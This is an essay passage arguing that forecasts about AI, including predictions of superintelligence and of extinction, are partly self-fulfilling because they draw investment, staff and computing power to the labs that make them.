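Harro van Lente has described how a promise about a technology can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that the technology is coming, a company or government that ignores it seems negligent. His *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012) stresses that informal forecasts circulate throughout science and technology, alongside formal studies. Altman's blog posts and Musk's podcast remarks are informal forecasts.

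Forecasts about AI can be partly self-fulfilling. An executive predicts superintelligence within a few years. Investors who believe him pay for data centres, and competitors who fear he is right build their own. Researchers move to the companies with the most computing power. Better models follow, and people take them as confirmation of the forecast, although the money the forecast attracted helped to produce them. Moore's law is the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast, because chip companies used it as a schedule.

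Predictions of extinction can attract resources in the same way. Musk's fears led him to fund safety research and then co-found OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders attracted staff by promising a safer lab. A listener who hears that AI might kill everyone also learns that the speaker thinks it will be extremely powerful, and may decide to invest.

Rising investment is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts are true. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers, notes that early hype about fields such as nanotechnology is often far out of proportion to the results. AI differs from those fields because it already earns a lot of money. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to another Hindustan Times report. The theory applies better to superintelligence, which nobody has built, than to programs that write code for paying customers.

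Predictions about what AI models can do are partly self-fulfilling, because the enthusiasm they create attracts money for chips and engineers. Forecasts of medical abundance are less so, because money can't make cells grow faster or make a weak drug work.

People close to a technology are often less certain about it than those further away. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern when he studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles. AI may be an exception, since lab staff seem more confident of explosive progress than academics are.

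If every lab's leaders expect their rivals to keep trying to build superintelligence, they all keep trying, and each sees its prediction confirmed. The opposite belief could spread in the same way if labs could see their rivals slow down.
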